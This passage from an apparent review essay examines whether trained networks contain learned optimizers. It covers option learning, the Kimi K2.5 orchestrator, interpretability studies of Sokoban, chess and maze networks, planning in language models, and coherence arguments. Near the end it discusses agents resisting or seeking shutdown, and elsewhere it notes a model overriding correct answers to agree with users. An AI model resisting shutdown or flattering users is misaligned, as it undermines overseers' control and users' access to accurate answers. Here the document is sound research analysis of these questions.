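Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, reached a similar conclusion about option-critic itself. Its best-known result is that agents in the four rooms do better with more options. Liu and Jing compared agents that learned when to stop each option with agents that had to choose again after every step. In a version of the task where each move costs one point, the expected number of steps to the goal was:

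| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Extra options helped just as much when each option could last only one step, so their benefit came from having spares, not from long-running behavior. In each square, an option tended to settle on the first action that looked good, which was a bad choice in about 60% of squares. Adding options didn't improve any one of them, but it reduced the chance that all of them were bad in the same square from 59% to 4%.

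Liu and Jing then fixed the underlying problem. On the original version of the task, they had a single option take random actions a tenth of the time during the second half of training. This cut its expected steps from 306.7 to 55.4, about the same as eight options achieved without the fix.

The four-room grid has only 104 squares, and the original settings made options commit unusually fast. Liu and Jing's tests with neural networks also gave much noisier results for the stopping rule. Options may still help elsewhere, but the improvement in the four-room grid is no longer good evidence that a shared reward produces a working upper level.

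### Subgoals that emerge from prediction

Networks trained to predict behavior have given more encouraging results. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict expert agents' next actions and, to a lesser extent, their next observations. The experts had to visit colored locations in a given order while avoiding walls. Some moved around a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The data included no rewards and no labels showing which location an expert was heading for.

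In the grid version, the researchers could still read the expert's current subgoal from the network's internal signals, and the reading became more reliable as the expert's movements gave more evidence. They then tested whether they could use signals of this kind to control behavior. They froze the network and trained a small add-on for each subgoal, a matrix $U$ that changes the internal signal $e$ partway through the layers:

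$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Turning on the matrix for blue, for instance, made the network steer toward the blue location. The researchers turned on the matrices in the right order to make the network complete sequences that were in new orders and longer than any in its training, with a high success rate. These interventions are better evidence than reading the subgoals alone, because they show that something outside the network's normal computation can redirect its skills.

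Next, a second network called a metacontroller had to learn both the matrices and when to switch between them, without labels. It represents the current matrix by a code $z$ and updates it at each step by

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde{z}_t$ is a newly proposed code. When $\beta_t$ is near 0 the metacontroller keeps the old code, and when it is near 1 it switches to the new one. The training loss limited how much information the metacontroller could use but didn't penalize switching directly. Even so, $\beta_t$ stayed near 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. The metacontroller could see the whole sequence during this stage, including what the expert did later, which made the task easier.

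All of this depended on keeping the lower network frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together on the same loss, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very start. A plausible explanation is that the lower network learned to select where to go next, which made the metacontroller unnecessary.

The difference mattered for learning new tasks. The researchers gave a reward only when an agent completed a whole sequence of subgoals. An agent that chose individual actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of doing this by luck, so ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. When reinforcement learning chose codes for the frozen network instead, the agent learned to succeed most of the time, but success stayed close to zero with the jointly trained pair.

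The experiment gives good evidence that gradient descent can build retargetable skills from a loss with no term for subgoals, but much weaker evidence that it builds something to choose among those skills. The experts in the data pursued one subgoal after another, so a network needed to track those subgoals to predict the experts' behavior well. Engineers also designed the metacontroller and froze the network below it during training. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the environments were simple and controlled.

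### Parts that have no objective of their own

A network is modular to the extent that its parts do different jobs and changing one doesn't disturb the others. Modularity is easier to achieve than separate objectives. Kobayashi and colleagues found that their matrices worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that earlier layers compute the subgoal and later ones turn it into actions. This division of labor is useful, but it doesn't require the later layers to have an objective that they would pursue against the rest of the network.

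Many language models are modular by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, has 384 experts and uses eight of them for each token. An expert might specialize, but end-to-end training still adjusts it for its effect on the shared loss. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the options framework to such models. It describes the same gradient for stopping an option as option-critic does, so keeping the same experts for long would presumably also require a penalty for switching.

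Finding that one module of the warehouse robot handles routes would help an inspector predict which abilities the robot would lose if that module failed. The inspector would still have to find out whether the module minimizes travel time regardless of battery charge, or whether training has made it account for the battery.

### Training one model to direct others

Developers can also build in levels by having one model direct others. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that can split a task and assign the pieces to subagents it creates. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, while the subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model.

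Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents: unclear credit and unstable training. Some subagents can fail even when the final answer is correct, or do well when it is wrong. If five subagents look up facts and one gets its fact wrong, the reward for the final answer won't show which one it was. Backpropagation can't trace the error either, because gradients can't pass through the text that subagents return. On instability, *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* points out that when levels learn together, each one changes what the others have to adapt to.

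Freezing the subagents keeps the levels separate but also preserves the subagents' faults. In Dietterich's terms, the orchestrator can do no better than the best policy these subagents allow. If they tend to stop searching too early, the orchestrator can learn to give them smaller jobs or check their work, but its training won't correct that tendency.

Even with frozen subagents, Moonshot had to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. The reward during training was

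$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. On its own, it would encourage the orchestrator to create many of them for no purpose, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term measures success on the whole task. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the last term remained.

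Moonshot also measured the length of a task by its slowest branch. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and they take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps rather than the full 43. Only splitting up the 20-step job would shorten the stage.

Parallel work and accuracy both rose during training. Moonshot reports that on broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

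Serial collapse resembles the collapse of options but probably has a different cause. An agent in the four rooms can drop its levels without doing worse. Moonshot describes serial collapse as a local optimum, meaning that the orchestrator would do better by delegating but has to try it enough to learn this. The orchestrator kept delegating after the bonuses for it had faded, which is better evidence that the extra level was useful than we get from option-critic, where the margin is permanent. But Moonshot chose training tasks that were hard to finish without parallel work, so the result may not carry over to tasks where delegation helps little.

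In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents at once, but Zhang found that their public documents don't disclose whether the companies train that coordination. Zhang also surveys methods that train several members of a team and try to estimate how much each contributed, so freezing the lower level isn't the only approach. None of the works Zhang collected up to May 2026 used reinforcement learning explicitly to train the decision about when to stop.

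Moonshot's orchestrator resembles an outermost optimizer in one respect, because it assigns the subagents their work. But engineers put it in that position, and its objective comes from the user's request, so the objective may change from one task to the next.

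## What has been found inside trained networks

Moonshot's orchestrator directs other agents because engineers put it in charge. To find out whether gradient descent produces planners on its own, researchers have to look inside networks that nobody designed to plan.

They rely on probes, which show what information a network's internal signals contain, and on interventions, which show whether the network uses it.

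A planner that passes both kinds of test may still be a local optimizer, one skill among many in the system. A stronger candidate for an outermost optimizer would pass the retargeting test by pursuing a new goal just as well as the old one. It would also have to govern everything the system does.

### A Sokoban network with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The network that researchers have studied most closely, DRC, dates from 2019. It learned by reinforcement learning and has no built-in game simulator and no search procedure. It has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

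DRC behaves as if it plans. It outperforms MuZero, which has a built-in planner, and it solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. But a good set of heuristics might also benefit from extra computation, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside the network.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the numbers at a single square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that the step or push would never happen. They did far better than similar probes given only the board.

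When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much like the search from both ends that saved the warehouse robot so much computation. Sometimes the network replaced an obvious route that wouldn't work with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the arrows became more accurate predictions of what it did afterward.

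Individual examples of this kind are easy to over-interpret, so the interventions matter more. Bush and colleagues used 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In half of them the choice was where the agent walked, and in the other half it was where the agent pushed a box. The agent normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added the signal for "never" to squares on the short route and the signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. They then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

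| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same test with random signals | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same test with random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The real signals worked better than random ones in every layer, although the results for random signals varied a lot from one set to another. Across versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with clearer plans also gained more from extra time.

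### One plan, from first marks to first push

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network makes such plans. Their network had trained for two billion steps, eight times as many as the one Bush and colleagues used.

The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

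To test the labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps but let those channels respond to the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

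The network extends paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbors. In a simplified form, let $a(x)$ be the strength of "push right" at position $x$ in a row. A forward kernel passes a share $w$ of it to the next square:

$$a(x+1) \leftarrow a(x+1) + w\,a(x)$$

A box pushed right from $x$ lands on $x+1$, so the kernel encodes a little about the move's effect. Backward kernels start at the target and extend a path in the opposite direction. Other kernels let a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight.

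Taufeeque and colleagues follow one plan through a level where a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down:

1. The network detects the box and the target and marks a few squares beside each. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.
2. The kernels lengthen both routes from both ends and take them around the corners. Negative values at walls and at the target stop them from running on too far.
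3. On the box's square, each direction weakens the others. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, so it gains a small lead and soon suppresses "right".
4. The kernels spread this result along the route, which strengthens the path that starts with "down" while the other one fades.
5. The channels for the agent's own movement copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent pushes from behind. They also find a way for the agent to reach the box. A last set of channels picks out the next move.

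In a similar level, the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right", and both routes stayed active. The competition in step 3 therefore selects the route.

The network can backtrack, in the strict sense, when a path leads nowhere. In one larger level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight and eventually ran into a wall. The wall's negative value spread back along the path to the junction and weakened the first choice until the turn became stronger. The new path then connected with the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

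The simplified formula also suggests why DRC has trouble on big boards. If $w$ is 0.85, a signal keeps about 27% of its strength after eight squares but less than 1% after thirty. Multiplying $w$ by 1.2 gives 1.02, and the signal no longer fades. Taufeeque and colleagues made the equivalent change to the real network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 squares a side to 25. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck on a wrong path.

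### What the Sokoban planner is trying to do

The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training, so a good planner should prefer short routes. DRC usually takes them, but only because short paths tend to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two unfinished paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and one 7. The network chose the longer path when both were two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer path had three squares to go instead of two.

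The network therefore picks the path that connects first and most strongly. This rule differs from the training reward but gives nearly the same results on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a path's strength works as a score, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network compares the scores of competing paths. They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues predicted, with an objective that differs harmlessly from the one in training.

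This conclusion is fair, and the network is better evidence of a learned optimizer than the networks that learn regressions in context, because it chooses actions by working out where they lead. But the score isn't a separate, explicit objective, so someone could still object on the strictest reading of the 2019 definition.

The result also counts against Vendrov's claim that gradient descent doesn't select for search, at least for networks that can loop. The competition between directions appeared within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, and four more networks with different random starting points developed similar mechanisms. DRC's design helps a great deal, because each kernel applies to every square, so the network has to learn a rule for extending paths only once. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of another type and in a simplified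 version of Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The planner passes an easy version of the retargeting test. It reads the positions of boxes and targets from the board, so it can plan for new arrangements. The interventions by Bush and colleagues also made it follow routes it would not otherwise have taken, but they did not change its goal of getting boxes onto targets. A different kind of goal, such as lining the boxes up along a wall, would probably need kernels the network doesn't have.

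It is also unclear how much of the agent's behavior the planner governs. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. A component that compared whole schedules for pushing the boxes would be the best candidate for an outermost optimizer, but they didn't find one. They also saw cases where a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle altered the network's choice of plan.

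The nested account fits the warehouse robot best of the four. One process finds paths for the boxes and sets the goals for a second process, which finds paths for the agent. But each is a local optimizer, and both work only within a single game.

### A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes ignores the answer

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network processes each position once and outputs a move, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

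They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. In each one, they checked whether the network's choice depended on the player's second move in the winning line, which is the third move counting the opponent's reply.

In their main method, activation patching, they run the network on a slightly altered board and copy the signals for one square into a run on the original board. If the network's answer changes, the signals on that square mattered. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to take a probability of 50% down to about 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect.

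They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting this single connection, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, greatly lowered the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle, so they call this look-ahead and leave open whether the network searches. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as would happen if the network compared the two lines. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though the probes were much less accurate that far ahead.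 The connection that Jenner and colleagues had found was very important when the opponent replied by capturing the piece that had just moved, but it mattered much less in other kinds of puzzle.

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the network's final output was a different one. Some of the winning moves it switched away from were immediate checkmates.

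The look-ahead was working in these puzzles. Patching and probes gave much the same results as before, with somewhat weaker effects. But here the later layers increasingly favored safe play, while 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's signals away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

Steering does more than uncover answers the network already had, because with the same adjustment the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold play also works better in puzzles than in ordinary games, which makes the steering result a little harder to interpret. But the main finding doesn't depend on steering, because the winning move was present in an earlier layer and absent from the output.

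The network probably didn't learn the exception because these positions were too rare in training. The training objective doesn't explain the failure, since the network trains to imitate the choices of Leela's search program, which put an average of 93.1% of its search into the correct move on these positions.

If the network had one process that chose moves by their consequences, it should have played a checkmate that it had already found. Its behavior looks more like the result of competing mechanisms, one that looks ahead and another that favors caution. Both serve the goal of winning, though, so the network has several ways of choosing a move rather than several goals. The result therefore gives little evidence about how a system would handle goals that really conflict.

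### A maze network with several targets

A study of a small network trained to guide a mouse to cheese comes closer to testing for separate goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Alex Turner, concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context. They found eleven channels that track the position of the cheese.

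They then tried to send the mouse elsewhere by changing those channels, without further training. As a forum post of the same name describes, changing one number out of tens of thousands was enough to attract the mouse to a nearby location. This worked reliably only for places toward the upper right of the maze.

Mini and colleagues also scored how readily the altered network took the path to each square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either. They concluded that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

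The network did well on the retargeting test but did not fully pass it. Something in the network takes a location as input and steers toward it, and researchers can supply a false location. But a planner with a single goal register should go to any reachable square written to that register. This network responded well in some places and poorly in others, and seemed to keep several partly separate records of where the cheese was.

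The team's statistical analysis also suggested that the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for path length. This would be expected of a drive that responds to nearby cheese, but not of a planner that sees the whole maze, which would have no use for straight-line distance once it knew the path.

Of the systems discussed here, this one gives shard theory its most direct support. But the network has only 3.5 million parameters, and its training did little to reward weighing one goal against another. A network that had to trade off cheese against another goal might develop a shared scale for comparing them.

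*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later extended the work to an agent with several items to collect. It reports that the agent doesn't develop a specialized channel for each target. The agent selects among them mainly by marking regions of the maze with strongly negative values, which become much more positive as it collects the items. If this is right, someone looking inside the network for a separate drive behind each target might not find one, even though the agent pursues the targets one by one.

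### Planned words in language models

A language model can end a line of verse on a rhyme more easily if it picks the rhyming word before starting the line. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Its method, circuit tracing, maps how features inside a model influence one another as the model responds to a particular prompt. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts such analysis among the strongest evidence for planning in language models. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that each of these explanations holds only for its own prompt. Their account of DRC comes from the weights, so it applies to every level.

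Much of the other evidence comes from probes that predict a model's later words from its current internal signals. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that such predictions aren't enough to show planning. The numbers that follow 0, 2, 4, 6 are easy to predict, but a model can write them without a plan. Under the paper's definition, a model plans only if it works backward from the word it is aiming for. If it is planning to write "Austin", a representation of "Austin" must help cause the words that lead up to it, such as "is".

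*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes signals that merely fit a plan from places in the network where changing the plan changes the output. It uses activation patching to find those places, as the chess researchers did.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming values from the internal signals of a Llama and a Qwen model as they generated random samples. The probes did much less well for values further ahead. Their predictions improved as the models wrote more, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The paper interprets this as mostly short-range planning that strengthens as context builds up. The improvement could also come from the models' output settling into a more regular pattern, which would be easier to predict with or without a plan.

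Even the best example here is a local optimizer. A planned rhyme guides the choice of words in one line, and once the line is finished the model can plan for a different word. This planner is more retargetable than the Sokoban planner, since its target can presumably be almost any word the model knows. But we can't tell from the plan for one line what chose the subject of the poem, or whether the same process would choose the model's actions in a programming job. Planners of this kind are compatible with the nested account, the account based on drives, and a single outermost optimizer that delegates the wording.

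### Many small rules

Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with many heuristics and no general procedure. In a simple hypothetical case, one heuristic narrows the answer to the 80s and another narrows it to numbers ending in 4. Together they give 84, though neither can add.

The arithmetic result shows that a skill that looks like one algorithm can come from many small parts, as Vendrov expected. It also weakens any argument that a network must contain a planner because it performs well on problems that people solve by planning. It isn't direct evidence about drives, since arithmetic involves no goals.

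Work on the board game Othello produced more mixed results. A network trained only on sequences of moves developed an internal record of the board that researchers could read. This record explained only part of the network's behavior. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that later investigators found the same network also using a variety of brittle heuristics to make its predictions.

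Li and colleagues propose stricter criteria for saying that a network has a "world model", meaning an internal representation of the situation it is dealing with. A simple readout should recover some simplified state of the world from the network's signals, and do so better than it would from the raw input. That state also shouldn't just be the answer the task requires. To count as causal, the representation must also affect the output in a predictable way.

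By these criteria, good performance doesn't prove that a system has a world model. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe by looking up positions in a table, without representing anything about the game. Vafa and colleagues (2024) instead judge a system's world model by its behavior. Both approaches are useful, but only these criteria can distinguish between two systems that have performed equally well so far.

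The criteria are also weaker than they may sound, because a network can meet them by representing only the current state, while a planner must also predict what its actions would do. DRC does more than track the board, because its kernels encode some of the effects of each move.

Combinations of a general method and competing heuristics may also be common in language models. Sandmann and colleagues point to two cases that resemble the forgotten checkmates. In one, when the prompt includes false examples, a model's middle layers contain a correct answer but its final layers replace it with a wrong one. In the other, reported in 2026, a tendency to agree with the user overrides the correct answer. These findings fit drives better than a single optimizer that uses everything the model has worked out. But a model trained to please users might override a correct answer because pleasing them is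 its objective, so the overriding alone doesn't rule out a single optimizer.

Li and colleagues also describe "local" world models, which affect a network's behavior only in some situations. They speculate that these are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If so, an outermost optimizer would have to build its predictions from many partial models, and it could plan only as well as the model covering its current situation allowed. A warehouse robot, for example, might plan well among the shelves, where it has a detailed model, but rely on a few simple rules in the parking lot.

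## Does competence require a single consistent objective?

Researchers have found planners inside trained networks, but none that clearly controls everything its network does. According to an older argument, which doesn't depend on a system's internals, any sufficiently capable system will act as though it had one consistent objective, because inconsistency wastes resources.

### Paying to go in circles

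Suppose the warehouse robot can wait between jobs in any of three parking bays. It prefers bay A to bay B, bay B to bay C, and bay C to bay A, and it will use 1% of its battery to move to a bay it prefers. Starting in A, it moves to C, then to B, then back to A. It has used 3% of its battery and still prefers C to A, so it could complete this loop 33 times on a full battery.

Philosophers call this a money pump, because in the usual version a trader collects a fee for each swap. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. Without that knowledge, the loss might come from poor foresight rather than a flaw in the preferences.

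The best-known theorem behind the argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The robot in the parking bays violates this.
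- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome $x_i$ a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

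$$\sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. If the robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers, two parcels for certain are worth 2 and an even chance of five or none is worth 2.5, so it takes the gamble.

The coherence argument combines the theorem with the money pump. An agent that violates the axioms can lose things it values and get nothing in return. A very capable agent won't let that happen, so its choices will satisfy the axioms, and one utility function will describe them all.

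Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is only about a pattern of choices. A system can act like a single optimizer without containing one, as in the example of the thrown ball.

### Every behavior fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, whose summary of Yudkowsky's argument came up earlier, thinks that even the claim about behavior is nearly empty. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ a possible next action. For any agent at all, we can define

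$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent then gets the highest possible utility at every step, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function of this kind. So does the robot that circles between parking bays, if its preferences can be about whole histories and not just where it is parked. Its lost charge counts as a loss only if we assume it cares about charge.

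*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. One way to restore a connection is to restrict which utility functions count, for example to short ones. For a robot that makes ten moves in any of four directions, Shah's function has to cover over a million sequences of moves, while a function that counts parcels delivered can be described in a few words. If a short function correctly predicted a robot's choices in new buildings, we would have learned something substantial about the robot, but the axioms don't require the function to be short.

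Another restriction would let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Circling would then be irrational for any robot that values charge. But such a utility function leaves out much of what people care about. Whether someone has kept a promise, for example, depends on what they said earlier.

A defender of the coherence argument can appeal to training instead. An agent that runs in circles will score poorly in almost any reinforcement-learning environment that scores later outcomes, so training should remove the habit, along with any strange preference for histories full of circling. This is a good reply, but it depends mostly on the scoring of outcomes, which the theorem does not assume. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and denies only that the theorem is a reason to expect them.

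Grace (2021) defends a weaker claim than the traditional one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A force toward goal-directed behavior can exist without being strong enough to produce perfect consistency, and this seems the right way to understand the effect of training.

The more often inconsistency reduces performance, the more strongly training pushes against it. If the robot circles once every shift, it loses 3% of its charge every shift, which is enough for training to push clearly against the circling. If it circles only when an unusual set of bays is free, once in 100,000 shifts, the average loss is 0.00003% per shift, which has almost no effect on training. Training therefore favors consistency among choices that the robot often has to make. In the original warehouse, delivering and charging never conflicted, so there was no pressure to put parcels and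 charge on a single scale.

### Options that an agent can't rank

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes a different part of the argument. People in AI safety often write as if a theorem proved that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this claim about expected utility.

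Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a set of bets can guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent who violates the axioms can be led into a sure loss, and Gustafsson offers one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. His arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

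Thornley argues that completeness is a real constraint, even though an agent always has to choose something, because it rules out one of the two ways an agent can lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case, which completeness rules out, a preferential gap.

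In the standard money pump against gaps, the agent owns the egg with the dollar. It can swap this for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and lose a dollar, though it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, after giving up the egg and dollar, it would keep the album.

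This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can look ahead. Suppose the policy ruled out one option at the second step because the agent had turned down something better, and the only other option was worse still. Both options would then be worse than what the agent gave up, so an agent that looked ahead would have refused the first trade.

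The policy requires memory, because the agent must keep track of what it has turned down. Critics also suspect that the policy in effect completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg and dollar for the album, it acts as though it prefers the album to the egg alone. Each such choice settles another comparison, so after many choices the agent might act like an ordinary maximizer.

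Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule for choosing among whole plans. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A commenter on the paper objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent settles the comparisons when it picks its plan. That may be true of a single run. But the agent could pick a different plan if it started again in the same position, and adding a small bonus to one plan wouldn't reliably make the agent choose it, whereas it would if the agent were merely indifferent between the plans.

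Philosophers disagree about whether gaps in an agent's preferences are a defect. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, only Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that rules out cycles containing a strict preference. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, regards agents with gaps as already open to money pumps. He argues that they face a further problem, because any plausible decision theory for them will violate transitivity if it includes the plausible principle that one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative.

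The dispute matters in practice because a slight change in circumstances can lead an agent with complete preferences to resist or seek shutdown. Thornley hopes that developers could train an agent to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, even when its circumstances change slightly, so that it would have no reason to resist or seek shutdown after such changes.

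His argument refutes a supposed proof that capable agents must have complete preferences. It doesn't show that gradient descent would produce agents with incomplete preferences. One critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with such preferences, and a market may be one.

### A committee with two vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts from financial markets. It is very hard to extract free money from a market, yet a market in general has no utility function. The trades it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which can differ between two markets with identical prices. Wentworth models such a system as a committee in which every member can veto a change.

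A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, has a convenient example. The two authors share a pizza, and each gives every topping a score:

| Pizza | David's score | John's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

David and John accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza. They will trade mushroom for pepperoni, which raises David's score from 1 to 2 and John's from 2 to 3. They won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John prefers mushroom, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David prefers anchovy.

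This committee can never trade its way back to a pizza it has already given up, because every swap it accepts raises both scores. Yet no single utility function describes its choices. The committee won't trade between mushroom and anchovy in either direction, so those two would need the same utility. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility too, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

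Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, including preferences that depend on how the system reached its present state. He left out uncertainty, which he called a wide-open problem. He suspected that a scan of a human brain would reveal something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to a single one. His result doesn't support that guess because, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it shows how a system's choices can be described but not whether the system contains anything matching the description.

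### Why the committee might merge

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, later persuaded Wentworth that the committee avoids sure losses but still misses gains, and that its members could do better by signing a contract.

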